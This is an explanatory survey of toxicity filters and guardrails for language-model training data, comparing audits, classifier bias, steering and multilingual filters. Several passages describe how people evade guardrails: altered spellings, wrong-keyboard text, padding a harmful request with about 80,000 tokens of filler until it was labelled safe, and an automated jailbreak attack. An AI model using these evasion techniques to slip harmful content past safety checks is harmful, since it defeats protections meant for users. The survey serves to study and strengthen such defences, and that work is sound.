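A guardrail's label therefore doesn't prove that a filter missed something harmful. If the students' 91.3% also held for MD-Judge's 2,948 sentences, only about 260 would be worth removing, or one in a thousand of the sentences that passed the filters. But the students' judgements are uncertain too. The students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. Stranisci and colleagues also deliberately picked many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so the 500 probably contain more doubtful cases than flagged text in general. A reader may also consider a sentence toxic but still want to keep it in a training corpus.

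### Who gets flagged

The audit also compared how often each of the four filters flagged sentences about different groups. The percentages below cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged.

| | Cisgender | Transgender | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
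| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 98.7% |

Because of that restriction, the table shows that C4's list flagged three quarters of the sentences about transgender people that at least one of the four filters caught, not three quarters of all such sentences. Among the caught sentences, all three guardrails were at least about one and a half times as likely to call a sentence unsafe if it mentioned transgender people.

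Stranisci and colleagues interpret this as over-flagging of marginalised groups, which would remove them from the training data and then again from the model's answers. That is plausible and fits what Dodge and colleagues found in C4, but the rates alone can't separate bias from a difference in the text. If web pages that mention transgender people are more often pornographic, an unbiased system would also flag those pages more often. The Central American figures look especially odd because a word list and two different guardrails all had rates close to 100%. Many near-copies of one sexual advertisement could explain this, though that is only a guess. Dolma's classifier flagged both groups less often than the cisgender baseline, so the problem does not affect every filter.

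### Scoring a page by what could follow it

Researchers at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, tried early on to detect harmful meaning without relying on particular words. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, wrote short "trigger phrases" that were typical of the rhetoric they wanted to remove, such as a claim that campaigners for social justice hate white people. They then used a language model to calculate how likely each phrase would be as the next thing on a page:

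score(*d*) = the highest value of log *p*(*t* | *d*) over all trigger phrases *t*

Here *d* is an excerpt from the start of the document, and *p*(*t* | *d*) is the probability that the model assigns to the phrase *t* following *d*. The filter removes the document if its score is above −4.0. The phrase would be much more likely to follow a page of white supremacist argument than a page about gardening, even if the white supremacist page shares no words with the phrase.

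Eleven Cohere employees checked a sample and found that 9.43% of the documents proposed for removal were harmful, about fourteen times the 0.66% rate among those to be kept. Another 5.86% of the documents proposed for removal discussed or argued against harmful views, and 83.16% were harmless. If the group proposed for removal was the top tenth of the corpus by score, as the paper seems to imply, deleting it would catch about 61% of the harmful pages. The −4.0 threshold used for training removed only 3.7% of the corpus, so it probably caught a smaller share.

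Ngo and colleagues always ran a word list first, so the new step could only remove pages that the list had passed. They report that Perspective would have missed most of the pages the new step removed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because most of those pages were harmless. The training results are better evidence. Models with 355 million parameters produced less toxic text, as scored by Perspective, when their training data had gone through both steps rather than the word list alone. They also did better on two standard language tests, although models trained on unfiltered text did best.

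The method checks only the start of a page, so it would miss insults that appear below a recipe on a cooking forum. Ngo and colleagues found that phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia. The method worked with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, but models of 128 million and 355 million did not reliably find related text. The scoring model had also been trained on unfiltered web text, since a model can assign a high probability to a racist argument only if it has learned how such arguments go.

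### When stricter filtering makes a model worse at recognising abuse

The same dependence creates a problem for models trained on filtered data. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre and colleagues conclude from the experiment mentioned earlier that developers may have to choose between a model that writes less toxic text and one that is better at recognising it. They add that later fine-tuning reduces the effects of such choices but does not eliminate them.

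*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that Longpre's toxicity filter also lowered scores in most areas of question answering. In Dolma's experiments, by contrast, the stricter threshold improved scores on general tests. The experiments used different filters and different data, so both results could be right. Dolma's threshold was extreme and probably removed much text unrelated to toxicity.

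Li and colleagues argue that the choice is less stark when later training is considered. They trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the data. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, so any change came from the added text. As the share of 4chan text grew, the models became steadily better at distinguishing toxic statements from harmless ones.

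Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so it stores many of them along overlapping directions. The team measures the overlap for a concept *i* as

entanglement(*i*) = the highest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

where each *v* is a vector of length 1 that points in the concept's direction. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction entirely to itself, and 1 means that it shares a line with another. In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and became less so as the team added examples. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen little toxic text can't suppress it without disturbing other concepts. In the larger models the evidence is more modest. Simple classifiers reading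 the models' internal activity detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model with 25% 4chan text.

To test whether this helps in practice, Li and colleagues used steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a concept during text generation. The table gives toxicity scores from Perspective (0 to 100) on prompts about minority groups. The number in brackets is the model's prediction error on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

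| | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 (2.60) | 36.3 (2.63) | 19.8 (2.88) |
| With 10% 4chan | 49.5 (2.62) | 16.3 (2.65) | 2.6 (3.23) |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering it was much less toxic, with almost no increase in prediction error, and its toxicity score was lower than the C4 model's under strong steering. The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where the C4 model scored 24.8 and the 4chan model 20.1 under weak steering. Toxicity under steering began to rise again once the share of 4chan text passed 10%.

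The team also tested the models with an automated attack that searches for text likely to make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about equally often against both models (80% for C4 only and 82% with 4chan). Strong steering cut these rates to 46% and 38.5%, respectively.

These results give developers a reason to test a toxicity filter before assuming that it helps, but they are a weak argument for leaving toxic text in. The benefit depends on someone applying the steering or further training, and anyone who downloads the base model can skip that step and get the more toxic version. Perspective did all the scoring, and it missed about half of the toxic pages in Mendu and colleagues' test, so the steered models may avoid openly rude text but still produce insinuation. Li and colleagues also treat C4 as almost free of toxicity, although their "clean"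 models were probably trained on some toxic pages too. The toxic text they added came from a notoriously abusive forum, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model benefits from training on the subtler harmful text that word lists miss.

A simpler way to keep the ability to recognise abuse is to put it in a separate model, such as HateBERT. A developer could then filter the main model's data strictly and leave detection to the separate classifier, although HateBERT's results in the 2026 audit show that training on abusive text doesn't guarantee a useful filter.

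## Disguised spelling and indirect wording: tests of toxicity classifiers

Most research on disguised text comes from content moderation, where platforms use classifiers to check comments, posts and prompts. People who want to insult others on a moderated site have a reason to alter a slur or replace it with a code word, so researchers have built tests for both. The classifiers in these tests are usually larger than those in pretraining filters, and the texts are much shorter than web pages, so the results are only indirect evidence about training-data filters.

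### What altered spelling does to a filter

Writers disguise harmful text by replacing letters with similar-looking symbols, inserting spaces or punctuation, dropping or reordering letters, using emoji in place of words, or writing one language in the script of another.

Changing a single letter gets a word past a blocklist, but a transformer fails more gradually. Most common words have their own entry in its fixed vocabulary of tokens, and the model encounters each entry in thousands of contexts during training. An altered word has no entry, so the tokenizer splits it into fragments or single characters. These fragments also occur in many unrelated words, so they give the model little information about the original word.

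In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) measured the effect with 3,728 English statements averaging about nine words. They ran the statements through two versions of BERT (a widely used transformer) trained to detect hate speech, and through two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of hateful statements each one flagged.

| | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
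|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open expression of hatred | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Swapped letters | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| Missing letters | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Added spaces | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Symbols for letters | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |

The altered statements also differ in wording from those in the top row, so spelling alone does not explain the differences in results. SiftNinja flagged more statements with added spaces than plain ones, presumably because of the different wording.

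These rates may also make the classifiers look better than they are. The published examples alter a verb or an insult but leave the name of the targeted group intact, so a classifier that flags text because it contains the name will still flag them. BERT 1 seems to do this, since it also flagged 79% of neutral statements that mentioned a group. As a training filter, it would catch some disguised abuse but also delete much of the harmless text about the same people.

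The same problem affects the results for other languages. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) wrote similar tests in ten languages for *Multilingual HateCheck* and ran them on a multilingual transformer trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. The model flagged 95.2% of hateful French statements with symbols in place of letters, but also about a third of neutral French statements that named a group. It flagged smaller shares of hateful statements written in Latin letters instead of their usual script, 76.5% for Mandarin and 60.9% for Arabic.

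### Normalising the text before scoring

Normalisation converts text to a standard form before the filter scores it. A program can put everything in lower case, remove accents and invisible characters, and replace symbols with the letters they resemble. A pretraining pipeline could normalise a temporary copy used only for scoring, so the training text would keep its original spelling.

Normalising text takes little computation and works with any filter, including a word list, but it can only reverse changes that someone has anticipated. It also creates false matches, such as the one between a French verb and the name "Peter" in the Apertus index. Converting digits to letters would garble prices, dates and chemical formulas. Some changes can't be reliably reversed, because a symbol can stand for several letters and a deleted vowel leaves nothing to convert. A developer could score both the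 original and the normalised copy and use the higher score, which would catch more disguised text but combine the false alarms from both versions.

### Reading characters instead of words

Another defence is to do without a fixed vocabulary. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) built a classifier that reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters. An English letter is one byte, so the classifier receives every letter of an altered word, including the unchanged ones.

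Single bytes carry little meaning, so the model learns how to group them. At each position in the text it forms blocks of one, two, three and four bytes and computes a vector for each. It then combines the vectors:

vector at position *i* = the sum over block sizes *b* of *p*(*b*, *i*) × *X*(*b*, *i*)

Here *X*(*b*, *i*) is the vector for the block of size *b* at position *i*, and *p*(*b*, *i*) is its weight. The weights at each position add to 1, and the model learns how to set them. The model then averages neighbouring positions to shorten the sequence and passes the result to an ordinary transformer.

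To test the byte model, the team took English news comments and gave each letter a set chance of being swapped for a random substitute from a hand-made table. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. On unaltered comments, the byte model did about as well as the older Perspective service and two transformers with fixed vocabularies. As the share of altered letters rose from 10% to 50%, all four got worse, but the byte model scored highest at every level.

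Lees and colleagues then trained two of the models further on comments with 30% of the letters altered. The byte model returned to its original level, an AUC of 86.0%, while a fixed-vocabulary model, mT5-small, reached 84.5%, about two points below its score on unaltered text. The 1.5-point difference between them suggests that training on altered examples mattered more than reading bytes. The training alterations apparently came from the same table as the test alterations, so the recovery doesn't show how either model would handle other substitutions. The team also says the test was not meant to represent the disguises people really use.

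Google's Jigsaw unit, which runs Perspective, launched the byte model in December 2021 for ten additional languages and left the existing ones, including English, on their older models for the time being. Readers therefore can't assume that English Perspective scores in research come from a model that resists altered spelling. This will be impossible to check after December 31, 2026, the last day of service according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure for research.

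### Training on altered examples

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested this defence on a larger scale in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. Their guardrail model has 0.6 billion parameters and labels prompts and answers in Russian and English as safe or unsafe. Of its 464,092 training examples, 38,729 are copies altered by one of eight transformations. The team altered both harmless and harmful examples, which should discourage the model from treating odd spelling as a sign of harm.

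The table gives its results on Russian prompts, before and after alteration.

| | Clean | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for harmful prompts | 0.946 | 0.852 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 4.1% | 12.3% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 5.3% | 13.9% |

Altered spelling tripled the share of harmful prompts that the model missed, even though Oblakov and colleagues had trained it on most of the transformations in the test. They acknowledge that they withheld none of the eight training transformations, so for these the score measures how well the model handles new sentences with familiar disguises. They also consulted this test set while developing the model, which may have inflated the score.

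The test included three transformations that were absent from training. Two only change the whole text to capitals or lower case, and the third rewrites the prompt in informal language. The model missed 30.7% of harmful prompts rewritten informally, compared with 8.1% to 13.6% for the five transformations it had trained on. Informal rewriting changes the words rather than the letters, so this result is better evidence about indirect wording than about new spellings.

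An error during development provides better evidence on new spellings. One transformation imitates text typed with the wrong keyboard layout, and for a time the team's training and test programs used conversion tables that differed in only a few letters. The model missed 67.5% of the harmful prompts altered with the test table. After the team matched the tables and rebalanced the training examples, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. The two versions of the model also differed in other ways, so the conversion table may not account for the whole improvement. In a separate comparison on an earlier version, removing the keyboard examples from training raised the miss rate from 35.7% to 62.6%. Both results suggest that the model had learned particular substitutions rather than a general ability to recognize disguised text.

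This is a serious limitation for a pretraining filter, because web crawls contain many years of spellings from communities the developer may never have heard of. A new disguise might affect the filter as little as a change of capitals or as much as the unfamiliar keyboard table. To find out, a team would have to leave whole classes of disguise, preferably several at a time, out of the filter's training data and then test the filter on them.

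Training on altered text also led to more false alarms. Over six rounds of new data and one change to the training method, the share of disguised harmful prompts caught and the share of disguised harmless prompts flagged repeatedly rose or fell together. The finished model flagged 26.2% of harmless prompts typed in the wrong keyboard layout.

Larger guardrails did fairly well on the same altered prompts. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard missed 15% of the harmful ones and flagged 5% of the harmless ones, while the 0.6-billion-parameter version missed 21% and flagged 12%. Model size may therefore help, but Alibaba's report on Qwen3Guard gives no results for altered Russian, so the model's training data could also be part of the reason.

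### When the writer can query the classifier

Someone with access to a classifier can try one wording after another until the label changes. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on five language models trained to label Bangla text as positive, negative or neutral. The study offers some evidence on whether training on attacks helps outside English and Russian, although it covered sentiment rather than toxicity, and its attacks changed words and sentences rather than spelling.

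The team retrained every model on three sets of attack examples: paraphrases, text translated into English and back, and a mixture of all attack types. After training on the mixture, paraphrasing still changed 14.1% of the labels that had been correct, back-translation changed 20.7%, and BAE, an attack that uses a language model to choose replacement words, changed 51.7%. Training on the mixture worked as well as or slightly better than training on a single type against every attack. For example, BAE changed 56.2% of correct labels after training on paraphrases alone.

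Ahmed and colleagues have not yet run the matching test on models without the defensive training, so it is unclear how much the training helped overall. In their earlier test of one model without it, paraphrasing succeeded about 13% of the time, no higher than the rate after the training. This comparison gives no sign that the training worked against paraphrases, but it doesn't show that the training failed, because the two figures cover different models and data.

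Some of the successful attacks may also have changed the sentence's meaning. The team checked meaning with an automatic similarity score and no human readers, and one of their own examples of a successful paraphrase means something different from the original. If replacing a word turns a positive sentence neutral, the classifier is right to change its label.

### Detecting the disguise itself

A filter could also look for disguised words and leave a later step to judge whether the text is harmful. In *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks*, Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2023) built a detector that marks altered words and names the type of alteration. They wrote a program to disguise important words in ordinary English, Spanish, French, Italian and German text, then trained transformers to find those words.

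The best multilingual model had a weighted F1 score of 0.88. It scored 0.90 on news commentary, 0.88 on general web pages and 0.87 on Wikipedia text. Its lowest score for any combination of language and source was 0.78, on English web pages, which is a problem for pretraining because most of the text comes from such pages. Huertas-García and colleagues suggest that crawled text is harder because it includes web addresses, computer code and formulas, which are full of legitimate symbols.

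The scores also come from text in which the team had planted the disguises. Altered words are presumably much rarer on the open web, so a larger share of the detector's flags would be false positives. Many of the correct flags would be on harmless text, because people also alter spellings in gaming slang and passwords. A developer would do better to send flagged passages to a stronger classifier, or to normalise only the flagged words, than to delete every flagged page.

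### Insinuation and code words

Spelling defences do not help when a writer uses ordinary words spelled normally. A code word gets past a blocklist until someone adds it, and adding it also removes pages that use the word in its usual sense. A classifier trained on open abuse learns to associate certain words and phrases with harm, and insinuation contains few of them. Even a model that processes the whole sentence may lack the necessary background, such as which group a nickname refers to.

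In HateCheck, the classifiers flagged implied contempt for a group less often than openly expressed hatred. BERT 1 flagged 88.6% of the open statements and 71.4% of the implied ones. The rates were 90.7% and 61.4% for BERT 2, 98.6% and 85.0% for Perspective, and 7.9% and zero for SiftNinja. In the ten-language version, the gap varied greatly. The table shows the percentages of openly dehumanising statements and of statements implying contempt that the multilingual model flagged.

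| | Open dehumanisation | Implied contempt |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 97.9 | 52.1 |
| Polish | 87.9 | 55.7 |
| Italian | 95.0 | 62.1 |
| German | 94.3 | 63.4 |
| Arabic | 92.9 | 75.2 |
| Hindi | 82.9 | 85.0 |

Hindi looks like an exception, probably because the model flagged nearly everything on the subject in Hindi rather than recognising insinuation. It also flagged about half of the neutral Hindi statements that named a group and 83% of the Hindi statements that quoted hatred to condemn it.

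Many of these statements also name their target, which makes them easier to catch than real coded language. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, is a better test of text without such names. Researchers sent the services more than five million queries, using four collections of test text. The services often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. All five missed too much implicit hate that used coded messages without a group name, especially when it was aimed at LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

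Training on examples seems to help less with insinuation than with altered symbols. Lees and colleagues trained their byte model on English texts with subtle toxicity, such as microaggressions, and the best version reached an AUC of only 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The fixed-vocabulary models they trained for comparison did no better. When they trained the byte model on hateful statements that used emoji, it classified 91% of the test statements correctly, though this figure can't be compared directly with an AUC. The labels may be part of the difficulty with subtle toxicity, since people disagree about whether a remark is a microaggression.

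Lowering Perspective's threshold to catch more insinuation would also flag more acceptable text, and Perspective already flagged 84% of the HateCheck statements that quoted hatred to condemn it.

### From short messages to web pages

Statements in both versions of HateCheck average about nine words. Dolma's classifiers score one sentence at a time, so these tests are closer to Dolma's filtering than to filtering that gives a whole page one score. Röttger and colleagues did not test Dolma's classifiers, though, and FastText would probably do worse than BERT on implied contempt because it largely ignores word order.

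Longer texts can make disguise either less or more effective, depending on the filter. C4's rule removes a page if it finds a single listed word. If a writer uses listed words ten times and disguises each one with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are disguised is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%, so the filter would still remove roughly two thirds of such pages. If nine of the ten are disguised, a classifier that averages over the page might miss the one plain slur, and Dolma's method could delete the sentence containing it but keep the nine disguised ones.

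Padding can also make a transformer miss harmful text. In one trial, Oblakov and colleagues surrounded a harmful request with about 80,000 tokens of filler, and their guardrail labelled it safe. The input was roughly twice as long as the team had verified the model could process, so this single result is weak evidence about ordinary pages, but it is a reason to score long documents in pieces.

Computing time limits how many of these defences a pipeline can use. HiveTraceGuard-Pro took a median of 14.3 milliseconds per text, the fastest of fifteen guardrails in its main comparison. At that rate, one copy checking one text at a time would need about 17 years for the 38.7 billion documents in the Olmo 3 web pool before deduplication. Developers can process texts in batches on many chips, but they would still have a strong reason to use a smaller classifier or to run the guardrail only on doubtful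 pages.

None of these studies trained a language model on disguised toxic text. Classifiers missed altered words in these tests, but a language model might still learn from them. The fragments that lead a classifier to miss an altered word could also make it harder for a language model to connect that word with the ordinary one. However, pretraining might include many examples of the same altered word in informative contexts, and the classifiers that Lees and colleagues retrained did learn to read substituted letters. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on the same invented facts, one in plain spelling and one in disguised spelling, then ask both about those facts in plain language.

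A language model doesn't need to decode indirect wording in this way. It learns how people use a word from the surrounding text, so it could learn a code word's meaning from the pages that use it, without ever seeing the slur it replaces. This is an inference from how language models learn, which the moderation tests don't measure.

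## Toxicity filters trained for several languages: Celadon and Apertus

A pipeline that filters several languages usually chooses a word list or classifier for each page based on its language label, so a mislabeled page can go through the wrong filter or none at all.

### Errors in the language label

Language identification works very well on clean text and much less well on web text. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) recruited volunteers, mostly language researchers, to label the language of lines from web pages. The test set has 373,230 lines in 109 languages. The team ran eight language identifiers on it and on several older test sets, including FLORES+, which consists of professional translations. The table gives F1 scores for four of the identifiers, averaged over the languages each one covers.

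| | FLORES+ | CommonLID |
|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 |
| FastText | 92.2 | 72.6 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 |

The two tests cover different languages, which may explain part of the drop. GlotLID's score of 68.6 is an average that gives a rare language as much weight as German, so it doesn't mean that GlotLID mislabels a third of the web. But the true scores for web text could be lower, because the team used existing identifiers to find pages for the volunteers, and text that no identifier recognised had little chance of entering the test.

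For a rare language, even a very low rate of false positives matters. Across 76 languages and all test sets combined, GlotLID gave a language's label to about 0.1% of the text in other languages. Suppose a crawl of a billion pages includes one million in a certain language. At that rate, GlotLID would give the same label to almost a million other pages. About half the pages sent to that language's filter would then be in languages it wasn't trained on, and those pages would also miss the filter for their own language.

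Pages that mix languages have no single correct label. When a line had no dominant language, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues kept a copy under each label, but a pipeline normally assigns only one. An English insult in a mostly Polish discussion would therefore go to the Polish classifier. Language identifiers can also mistake other languages for English. The team used a simple identifier to remove stray English lines from the other languages, but had to exempt five, including Irish, Shona and Nigerian Pidgin, because it mislabelled too much of their text.

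Romanised text is written in Latin letters but comes from a language that normally uses another script, such as Hindi typed on an English keyboard. The CommonLID scores don't measure how well identifiers handle it, because the team removed the script from each language code before comparing labels. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, the technical report on the Swiss Apertus models. They count 1,811 languages in FineWeb2 but only 1,868 combinations of language and script, so at most 57 languages have a label for a second script. For any other language normally written in a non-Latin script, romanised text has no correct label.

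### Celadon and Toxic Commons

Arnett and colleagues built Celadon, a toxicity classifier for nine languages, for use on old books and newspapers. Existing classifiers raised many false alarms on such text. One gave a toxicity score of 0.97 out of 1 to a French passage about a church bell, which quoted an inscription in capitals and contained scanning errors. It gave 0.99 to a passage of biblical dietary law.

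The team first created a labelled dataset, Toxic Commons, from 13 collections of public-domain text. It contains two million passages, a quarter of them in English and a quarter in French. German, Italian and Spanish account for 10% each, and Polish, Portuguese, Dutch and Latin for 5% each. The team ran the text through a program that corrects scanning errors, but some errors remained.

Meta's Llama 3.1 then rated every passage from 0 to 3 for each of five harms: bias based on race or origin, bias based on gender or sexuality, religious bias, bias against disabled people, and violence or abuse. The 15 human-annotated passages that guided these ratings all came from historical US newspapers. Arnett and colleagues could not afford to pay people to check the rest, so the labels in the other eight languages come from Llama alone.

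Celadon is a transformer of about 140 million parameters with a separate output for each harm. The team trained it on about 641,000 of the labelled passages, leaving out much of the harmless text, and tested it on another 133,000. It gave the same score as Llama for 98.5% of passages on disability bias and 79.9% on violence. However, about 98% of the training passages had a score of 0 for disability bias, so a classifier that always output 0 would do almost as well on that harm. On a measure weighted to account for the rarity of higher scores, Celadon reached 69.7% for disability bias and 74.5% for violence.

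The paper breaks down its main results by harm, not by language, so they don't show whether Celadon works as well in Polish as in English. Toxic Commons has five times as many labelled passages in French as in Polish, which is a reason to expect a difference. *Common Corpus* (2025), which documents the collection Celadon was built for, describes Celadon's performance as comparable to Llama's at more than 40 times the speed. Since the test treated Llama's labels as correct, comparable performance can only mean that the two usually agree.

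The pipeline does not simply delete what Celadon flags. It adds up the five scores and chooses a treatment:

| Total score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no single score of 3 | None |
| 4 to 6, or a single score of 3 and zeros elsewhere | Llama writes a content warning to go before the passage |
| 7 or more | Llama rewrites the passage to remove the toxicity |

Llama writes the warnings and the new versions in the language of the passage. PleIAs, the French company behind the project, says in its announcement *Detoxifying the Commons* that only about 1% of the data was rewritten. The company left it to future work to show that the procedure makes models less harmful.

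These rules are lenient. Each harm scores at most 3, so a passage must score on at least three of the five harms to reach 7. A text that promotes racial hatred and calls for violence, with the top score for both, totals 6 and stays in the corpus with a warning. A text that only implies a prejudice scores 1 for it, so it could imply three different prejudices and receive no treatment. Celadon adds to the leniency because it scores one step too low more often than one step too high. The team chose these lenient thresholds because public-domain text is scarce and they wanted to preserve its historical character.

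### The Apertus filter

The Apertus developers trained their own filter on Toxic Commons, but they used a much stricter definition of harmful. XLM-RoBERTa, a transformer trained on many languages, converts a document into an embedding, a vector that represents its content. A small two-layer neural network then turns the embedding into a toxicity score. Each of nine languages has its own network: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. In each language, the pipeline removes the 5% of documents with the highest scores.

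The small networks need fewer labelled examples than a classifier trained from scratch because they use what XLM-RoBERTa has already learned about each language. Running the transformer takes the most compute, and each page needs only one embedding.

The labels are more doubtful. Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted every Toxic Commons passage with a total score above 0 as harmful, because passages with high scores were rare. This rule would include an old newspaper account of a child's death that the annotators gave as an example, scoring it 1 for violence but noting that it was not toxic or offensive. Violence is also by far the most common label. Roughly 70% of the passages in Celadon's training set with any score above 0 had one for violence, assuming that the team's sampling made half the set harmless. The Apertus classifiers may therefore have learned to detect descriptions of violence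 at least as much as hatred.

The Apertus classifiers were also trained on books and newspapers, many of them two centuries old, but were used to score modern web pages. Arnett and colleagues had built Celadon because classifiers trained on web text failed on old documents. Classifiers trained on old documents could easily fail on web text too. Toxic Commons has no Chinese, so the developers trained the Chinese classifier on online comments labeled for toxicity related to sexuality, which gave it no examples of racial or religious abuse in Chinese.

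The toxicity classifiers cover nine of the 1,811 languages in the training data, or 0.5%. Those nine account for far more than 0.5% of the text, since English alone makes up a large part of it. Russian, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi are among the languages with no toxicity classifier. A hateful German page would also escape the toxicity filter if the language identifier mislabeled it as a smaller related language. The developers also ran a quality filter on 20 of the larger languages, but the rest went into training unchanged from FineWeb2.

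Even in English, the developers did not apply the toxicity filter to much of the text. They left out FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, two corpora selected for educational value, because they considered them already filtered. FineWeb-Edu supplied all the English web text in the first stage of training, which lasted for five trillion of the larger model's 15 trillion tokens and seven trillion of the smaller model's. Selecting for educational value doesn't remove everything harmful. Altemir Marinas and colleagues, for example, found a page of false vaccine claims in FineWeb-Edu.

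### Removing the same share in every language

A rule that always removes 5% takes no account of how much toxic text a language contains. Let *p* be the toxic share of the documents and *r* the share that the filter removes. Even a perfect classifier, which ranks every toxic document above every harmless one, can't avoid these minimum errors:

harmless share of what is removed = 1 − *p*/*r*, if *p* is smaller than *r*

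share of toxic documents kept = 1 − *r*/*p*, if *p* is larger than *r*

The table gives the results for a removal rate of 5%.

| Toxic share of the language | Harmless share of removed documents | Toxic documents kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | at least 80% | 0% or more |
| 2% | at least 60% | 0% or more |
| 3.9% | at least 22% | 0% or more |
| 8% | 0% or more | at least 37.5% |

If 1% of documents are toxic, at least four fifths of the removed documents are harmless. If 8% are toxic, at least three eighths of the toxic documents stay, and they make up at least 3.2% of the filtered corpus. The 3.9% row uses Mendu and colleagues' rough, English-only estimate of the toxic share of FineWeb.

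A real classifier does worse. If it caught only half of the toxic documents, nine tenths of the documents it removed would be harmless in the 1% case, and a fifth in the 8% case.

Developers still have good reasons to use a fixed share. They trained each classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless passages, a mix very unlike the web, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a page has a 90% chance of being toxic. The same score could also mean different things in Polish and Chinese, so a common threshold might remove 1% of one language and a third of another. A fixed share at least limits how much text a bad classifier can remove. To set a better threshold, developers would need people to label pages in every language, and where 1% of pages are toxic, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten toxic ones.

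### Training a language model on the harmful text

Toxicity filters can remove far too much text. In *Perplexed by Quality* (2022), Jansen, Tong and colleagues trained several classifiers on labelled tweets and ran two of them on a gigabyte of English text from OSCAR, a multilingual web corpus. FastText had an F1 of 89% on tweets, but it labelled 74.8% of the web documents as harmful. DistilBERT, a small transformer, labelled 78.7% as harmful. OSCAR's own tags marked only 23 documents in that gigabyte as adult content. The team retrained FastText on tagged adult pages and harmless text from sources such as Wikipedia and emails, but it still flagged 65.4%. It may have learned to tell web pages from other kinds of text, since nearly all its harmless examples came from outside the web crawl.

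They then tried a method based on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p*(*w*ᵢ | the words before it))

Here *N* is the number of words and *p*(*w*ᵢ | the words before it) is the probability that the model gives to the *i*-th word. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Earlier pipelines used a small model trained on Wikipedia to remove pages with high perplexity. Jansen and colleagues instead trained a model on 23,702 English pages that OSCAR had tagged as adult, and flagged pages with low perplexity.

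The model works from counts of short word sequences, so it is fast, scoring a gigabyte in about 50 seconds. With a perplexity threshold of 13.51, it had an F1 of 99% on the test set and flagged a more plausible 1.01% of the OSCAR sample.

The model did much worse on a part of OSCAR that had supplied no training pages. It caught only 4 of the 31 documents tagged as adult and flagged another 1,225 that had no tag, going by the explanation in the paper's text (its table seems to have the labels for misses and false alarms swapped). Jansen and colleagues regard the 1,225 as newly found harmful pages, but they don't report having read them, so some or most could be false alarms. They suggest the model had learned only the kinds of adult page in the first 900 files, which supplied all its training text.

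The best perplexity threshold was 2,906 with a small training set but fell to 13.51 with nine times as many pages. A simple model can reach such low perplexity only on text that closely resembles its training data, which suggests that many of the test pages were near-copies of training pages, perhaps repeated advertisements. The harmless test text also came from outside the web crawl, which would have made it easier to separate from the harmful text. Both points are inferences from the reported set-up, but they fit the poor result on unseen files.

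The method doesn't depend on the language, but for each new language it needs a collection of harmful pages to train on and a mix of harmful and harmless pages to set the threshold. The team tested only English, but thought that OSCAR might have enough tagged adult pages in 35 of its language collections. It estimated that scoring English, Russian, Chinese, German and French would take about 84 hours on its computers. The tags mark adult content, so a developer who wanted to remove racist text in Russian would have to collect Russian examples first, or translate the pages and use an English filter.

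### Filters for Portuguese and German

Developers who work on one language can put more effort into its filter. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, trained a toxicity classifier for a Portuguese web corpus of about 126 billion tokens. They built it on BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label 180,000 documents for training and 20,000 for testing. The classifier's F1 was 0.78 when they treated scores of 3 or more as toxic.

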